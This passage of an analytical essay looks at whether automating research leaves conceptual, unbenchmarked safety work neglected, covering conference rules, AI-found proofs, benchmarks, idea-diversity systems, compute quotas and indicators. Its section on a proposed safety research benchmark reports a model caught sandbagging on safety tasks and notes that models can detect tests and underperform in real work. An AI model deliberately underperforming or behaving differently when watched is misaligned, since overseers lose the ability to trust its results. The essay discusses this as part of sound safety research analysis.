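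*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reply from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, who agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have rewarded output for decades by counting papers and citations. In Doğan's view, AI has made this old proxy for understanding fail faster, and the medallists missed a chance to change it. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proofs without improving at the rest of mathematics. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Using proofs that a machine has found and checked would extend this practice.

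Nguyen's point is a good one when someone only needs to use a theorem. An engineer who needs to know whether a faster algorithm exists can accept the answer. The point is less helpful when people want the explanation, as is often the case in research on why neural networks behave as they do.

### Conference rules for papers that nobody understands

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of the same problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI has made it much easier for someone to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or the reasons for studying it. Such an author probably couldn't answer questions about the work or suggest what to study next.

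For STOC 2027, each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Everyone may use AI but should disclose how. Authors must also send a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a human author to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

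That last rule is a notable change for a field where a correct proof of an important theorem used to be almost enough. The video adds a test of the author's understanding, but a limited one, because reviewers don't have to watch it and an author could learn to explain a proof well with help from AI. The rules also don't favour new questions or definitions over solutions to old problems.

The number of papers hasn't fallen under the new rules either. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contains 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules, which the committee describes as experiments.

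### New ideas inside the proofs

Solved problems can also produce new concepts and questions, and the matrix multiplication result is a well-documented example. According to Maier, the November proof assigns certain mathematical objects a "price" that behaves like a distance. For matrix multiplication, the critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms, and the ratio 9/4 comes from its geometry. If other mathematicians find this price useful elsewhere, a pipeline aimed only at a famous answer will also have produced a useful definition.

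People also learned from the October result within weeks. Rafael Pass found an independent proof that constructs the method explicitly. Three other researchers extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind and showed that this style of argument could never prove an exponent below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the proof for other theorists. This work looks much like the simplification that the medallists fear losing, though few theorems will attract so much attention.

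The November proof also contained a result that its developers apparently missed. One step shows that testing whether all the items in a list are different takes a network whose size grows faster than the list. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, earlier results had shown only that problems of this kind need circuits of simple logic gates proportional in size to the input, and theorists had wanted a stronger result since the 1970s. Faisal reports that two outside mathematicians noticed the advance when they read the paper. OpenAI's Lean code covered a different kind of network, so *Go Check Yourself* proved in Lean that the result carries over to ordinary circuits.

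This supports the optimistic view, because work on one famous problem produced an important result on another. It also shows why people or agents need to read proofs after a computer has accepted them. The kernel accepted this step along with tens of thousands of other declarations, and nothing in its check marked the step as important. An agent could probably learn to search finished proofs for steps that answer other open questions, but that too works best when somebody has already stated the questions.

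### Theorems about trained networks

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about neural networks follows from its assumptions, but not that real networks satisfy those assumptions or that the conclusion is useful.

Suppose someone proves that a network's error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on the training data by at most √(d/m), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and m is the number of training examples. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained on about 1.2 million photographs, so the theorem would guarantee that its error rate rises by no more than √50, or about 710 percentage points. This is true of any network, because an error rate can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem wouldn't help anyone understand why AlexNet worked.

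Someone could improve the score by calculating each proposed bound for a hundred real networks and rewarding the smallest bounds that hold. Agents could hill-climb on that score and would probably find much better bounds. But a bound can be tight without explaining anything, for instance if it depends on a quantity that is itself unexplained. Choosing the right quantity is one of the main parts of developing a theory of deep learning, and researchers don't agree on how to recognise the right one.

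Abdelmoneum and colleagues, who work on machine learning theory, doubt that any single score can capture the value of research, but they note that software can often check individual steps. In their system, a person therefore supplies the hypothesis, and 23 specialised agents turn it into a draft paper. They aim to need at most ten human interventions, compared with about a thousand prompts in their usual way of working with AI.

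The team made two design choices to compensate for the missing score. They found that a single agent settled too quickly on a generic plan, so three agents now debate the plan, with one arguing for practical relevance, one for rigour and novelty, and one for a compelling story. They also keep the agents that do the mathematics partly separate from those that run the experiments, because when the two groups shared everything, they adopted the same framing and missed the same problems. The team reports that both changes improved the work, but offers this as engineering experience from early 2026. Better models may need less of this help, but value will still be difficult to measure.

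There is very little direct evidence about how automation affects machine learning theory. Studies of machine-generated ideas barely cover it. In mathematics, agents' ideas were not narrower than people's, but mathematics is a different subject, so that result may not apply. Among the 40 groups of results in Fortnow's list, one title concerns how much memory and data a learning method needs for regression, and none mentions neural networks. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the list covers theoretical computer science, where most work is about other topics. The lack of machine learning titles still fits the idea that agents start with areas that have many famous conjectures.

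### Definitions in alignment theory

Conceptual alignment research has even fewer conjectures for agents to work on. Much of it is a search for the right definition of a goal, deception or safe behaviour, and a proof checker cannot verify that a definition is the right one.

A researcher might define deception as stating something the system considers more likely false than true. Suppose an agent then proves that a training method eliminates deception, and Lean accepts the proof. The trained system could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. The mistake is in the definition, and a company that saw only "proved" and "no deception" might trust the system more than it should. A wrong definition does more damage in AI safety than in pure mathematics, where it mostly wastes time.

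Proof checkers could still help a great deal. Writing an argument in Lean forces people to state every assumption, which often exposes one they hadn't noticed. Agents could also test definitions by looking for absurd consequences. If a definition of "having goals" applied equally to a chess program and a falling rock, an agent might find that out in minutes, and the researcher could discard the definition. These checks would make part of conceptual work faster and more reliable, but a definition can pass all of them and still fail to capture what matters about the concept.

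Nobody appears to have measured how well agents do at this kind of work, or whether pipelines give it less effort than people would. The results in mathematics suggest that agents would make rapid progress on alignment theory if researchers could state its main problems as exactly as Erdős stated his problem about points in a plane. Stating them that exactly is itself conceptual research, and much of it would have to happen in agent foundations, a very small part of published safety research.

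## What could return effort to unscored work

### Researchers freed from scored work

People do most of this conceptual research now, and automation could give them more time for it. Suppose a team has six researchers on scored work and four on unscored work. If agents take over the scored work, three of the six can supervise the agents and the other three can move to unscored work, which then has seven people.

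That rules out absolute neglect but not relative neglect. If the agents do as much scored research as 60 people could, the unscored share of the team's work falls from 40% to about 10%. Moving all six people to unscored work would raise it to only 14%.

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) gives an economic reason for moving people to unscored work. It treats human judgement as a complement to AI, meaning each becomes more valuable as the other improves. It divides research into four stages (finding a question, finding an idea, producing designs and testing them) and multiplies a team's productivity at these stages together to get its overall productivity.

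Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a good question each month, and each question leads to 10 results. Raising the chance to 20% adds an average of 1 result a month. If agents make testing ten times as productive, the same improvement adds 10. But doubling the productivity of testing from there would also add 10, and a company may find it easier to buy computing power than to recruit people with good judgement.

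Their second model covers how people choose between tasks. AI can "open" a task by letting people with general skills do work that used to need a specialist, or "close" it by helping only those who already have rare skills. Tools that help only a narrow kind of mathematical modelling, for example, could draw talent away from the conceptual parts of theoretical physics. Similarly, if agents let a newcomer to safety research get a good benchmark result within a week, scored work may gain newcomers faster than experienced researchers leave it.

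The closest evidence comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Specialist laboratories hired more biologists after it appeared, according to a 2024 study by Cavalli that Agrawal and colleagues cite. So automating one step increased the demand for human judgement, but the new biologists were hired to validate and interpret the predictions. A safety team could likewise have its freed researchers check agents' results, which is useful but doesn't produce new threat models.

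Cheap labour sometimes goes to neglected work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff use Claude for jobs that otherwise wouldn't have been done, such as building exploratory tools. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. However, these repairs had an obvious score, the number of errors. People had put them off because they were tedious, not because they were hard to measure.

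Researchers also have personal reasons to stay with scored work. Someone with a scored problem can direct hundreds of agents and publish steadily, while someone looking for a better definition of deception may have no results after a year. In the natural sciences, researchers who use AI publish more papers and receive more citations than those who don't, which suggests a similar incentive. Chan and colleagues add that companies could use the time automation saves to advance capabilities, which would increase the need for oversight.

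Agrawal and colleagues assume that good judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years. Anthropic is less sure, and suggests that AI systems may fail at research taste for a while before getting good at it. Agents could then do the unscored work, but somebody would still have to assign it to them.

### A broad benchmark for safety research

Another approach is to give neglected work a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a forum post from November, proposes a large benchmark of how well AI models do safety research. It would cover many kinds of work, such as finding planted behaviours, defending models against jailbreaks and training small models to behave better, whereas AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench each test only one.

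AI companies already build or buy tasks like these and measure their models on them internally. A public version would show researchers which tasks they can safely delegate, and to which models. It would also give companies a leaderboard to compete on, and so a reason to buy more safety research tasks for training. The history of machine learning suggests that popular leaderboards attract effort, although most new datasets never become popular. Chan and colleagues also want more tests of safety research, because current tests of AI research skills mostly cover software engineering.

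The benchmark might also reveal *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. frmsaul points out that OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. A model that did much worse on safety tasks than on similar capabilities tasks would deserve investigation. But many models can detect when they are being tested, so a model could do well on the benchmark and still sandbag in real projects.

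A new benchmark can return effort to the work it covers but reduce effort on work that remains unscored. In the earlier illustration, a filter chose 96 scored ideas and 4 unscored ones from a pool of 1,000. Suppose a new benchmark lets the filter judge 100 of the 300 unscored ideas as accurately as it judges scored ones. The filter now chooses about 12 of those 100 ideas instead of one or two. It chooses about 2 of the other 200 instead of 3, because they face more competition. If all 300 ideas were safety research, the company could truthfully report that it was testing more than three times as many safety ideas, even though it was testing fewer of the ones that still had no benchmark.

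The proposal acknowledges that some questions are hard to score. For example, nobody can test whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models until those models exist. The proposal relies on researchers freed from other work to handle such questions, so the benchmark is only a partial remedy unless those researchers move to them.

Designing a benchmark is itself unscored work, and Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual research. It also has to be repeated, because models saturate benchmarks quickly. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations by early 2026. If a safety benchmark lasts a year, the people who can design a good one may spend much of their time designing replacements.

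Benchmarks also tend to favour tasks that AI can do alone. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this may be because benchmarks for how well AI helps a person are harder to design. An agent might be unable to write a good threat model but very good at finding holes in one, and a test of agents working alone could miss this. Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks. These trials are expensive because they need skilled participants, and for conceptual tasks someone would still have to judge whose answer was best.

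### Varied ideas without a loss of fit

Developers can also build variety into the system that proposes ideas. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku the biographies and paper titles of 24 researchers and asked for one research idea for each. Two pairs of researchers got nearly identical ideas, all about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of medical images.

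Their system, DivAlign, tries to avoid such repeats while still giving people ideas that suit them. They tested it on the profiles of 95 AI researchers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads up to 15 of a researcher's papers and summarises their past work, the tools and datasets they have made, and the gaps they have left open.
2. It writes five ideas for that researcher.
3. It rates how well each idea fits, by averaging three scores: whether the researcher could carry it out, whether they know the literature well enough to defend it, and whether it would stretch them.
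4. The system chooses one idea for each researcher. From each idea's fit it subtracts 0.2 times the idea's similarity to the closest idea it has already chosen for someone else.

Suppose one idea has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to an idea that a colleague has received. Its final score is 0.66. A second idea with a fit of 0.77 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.69, so the researcher gets the second idea.

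| How the system chose | Average similarity to the nearest other idea | Average fit |
|---|---|---|
| One idea from a short profile | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Best fit among five ideas from a detailed profile | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| The same five ideas, with the penalty for similarity | 0.608 | 0.773 |

The penalty made the ideas noticeably less repetitive and hardly reduced fit. Choosing only for variety clearly reduced fit. The bonus for uncertainty in the selection model had a similar effect.

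Better models alone may not solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the ideas, the similarity between ideas without the penalty rose from 0.663 to 0.689. Repetition also increased as the group of researchers grew, so it could be worse in a whole field than in a group of 95.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The same language model wrote the ideas and rated their fit, and nobody carried them out. Sixteen experienced researchers made 64 comparisons and more often preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas for breadth, distinctness and quality. But the other sets came from the short profiles, so the preference could be due to DivAlign's more detailed profiles as well as its penalty.

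DivAlign reduces repetition in general, but it probably wouldn't bring back a neglected direction, because it chooses only among ideas that fit what each researcher already does. If nobody in the group works on agent foundations, it is unlikely to propose ideas in that area. The study didn't test whether the method helps safety, interpretability or theory, because its 95 researchers worked on video understanding, medical AI, 3D vision, embodied AI and efficient AI.

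Other ways of adding variety have had mixed results. Assigning directions to agents kept their ideas varied in one Anthropic experiment but not in another. Requiring surprising ideas made the methods more novel but didn't consistently make models safer. A reserved budget is more dependable because it funds a direction regardless of what the agents propose.

### Choices by funders, regulators and company leaders

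People outside the automated research pipeline can set a budget for unscored work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that AI companies devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to transparent safety research. Gan (2026) uses an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to ask where the extra computing power for safety should come from.

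Taking effort from capabilities research delays more capable AI, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better services. Taking it from work for customers doesn't change when more capable AI arrives. In the main version of the model, a plan that took effort from work for customers, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial risk was lower. The best plan that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

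These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, which nobody knows. Another result may be more useful. In the model, fixing safety's share in advance had little downside, even before anyone knew how productive safety research would be, except when safety work also advanced capabilities. Regulators might therefore not need to get the size of a quota exactly right.

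A quota for safety computing power could still miss unscored work, because a company could fill the whole quota with scored experiments. Developing a threat model, for example, mostly takes people with time to think. Money for salaries, or a rule that some projects must have no benchmark, would support such work more directly. Outside funders could do a lot because conceptual work needs little computing power. Agrawal and colleagues similarly suggest that policy in fields such as theoretical physics should focus on developing people with the judgement to clear conceptual bottlenecks.

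Company leaders can redirect a lot of computing power when they think they have to. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and introduced safety monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing use, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). But the added computing power goes to monitoring existing systems, which doesn't show that research on new threats received any more.

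Competition discourages companies from returning effort to unscored work. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A company that funds conceptual research pays the full cost, while its rivals can read the published results for free. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this disadvantage, but regulators would need to check compliance.

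In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log what they use their chips for and publish audited totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and customers get 51%. They argue that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm such a large cut. But if the error is in percentage points, the audit could miss all of the safety research at a company that devotes only a few percent of its computing power to it.

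### Indicators that would show neglect

Funders and regulators also need to know whether safety research is keeping pace in the first place. Of the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, four seem most useful for this:

| Indicator | Sign that safety is falling behind | Main weakness | Does a leading lab publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Agents improve faster on capabilities tasks than on safety tasks | Few tests of safety research exist | Separate results, but apparently no regular comparison |
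| Staff surveys on how much AI helps | Safety teams report smaller gains than other teams | People misjudge their own gains | Anthropic, without a split between safety and capabilities |
| Headcount by team | Safety teams grow more slowly than other teams | It leaves out the work that agents do | Apparently not |
| Computing power by activity | Safety's share falls | Conceptual work needs little computing power | Anthropic, for one week |

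These indicators are more useful together. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, and AI doubles the first group's output and quadruples the second's. Safety's share of the company's research output falls from 20% to 11%, although the headcounts haven't changed.

Anthropic has published the most, but not enough for this calculation. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Comparing teams might be more reliable than using the overall figure. If safety and capabilities researchers both overestimated their gains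 by half, the ratio between those gains would still be right.

Anthropic's snapshot of how it used its computing power is the closest thing to a published indicator of relative neglect. Besides the 6% for safety, about 12% of the company's research computing power that week went to AI-driven research and development, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such measurements. Regular figures would show whether safety's share was falling.

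Outside evaluators can already see some information that the public can't. For its November assessment, METR reviewed Anthropic's staffing data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica. An evaluator with that access could report whether safety teams were growing more slowly than the rest of the company without revealing the size of either. Outsiders may also interpret the same evidence differently from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

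Chan and colleagues rate information about computing power as highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Such totals could hide a sharp fall at one company. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics would reveal a problem only after it had begun, and that evidence of good progress on safety could encourage companies to take more risks.

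None of the four indicators separates scored from unscored safety work. If a company moved all its threat modellers to benchmark projects, its safety headcount would stay the same, and its safety team's computing power and reported productivity would probably rise. Companies could fix this by recording whether each project has an agreed measure of success and publishing how many people work on projects without one. They would disagree about borderline cases, but even a rough count would show whether the number of researchers doing unscored work on a team had risen from four to seven or fallen to two.
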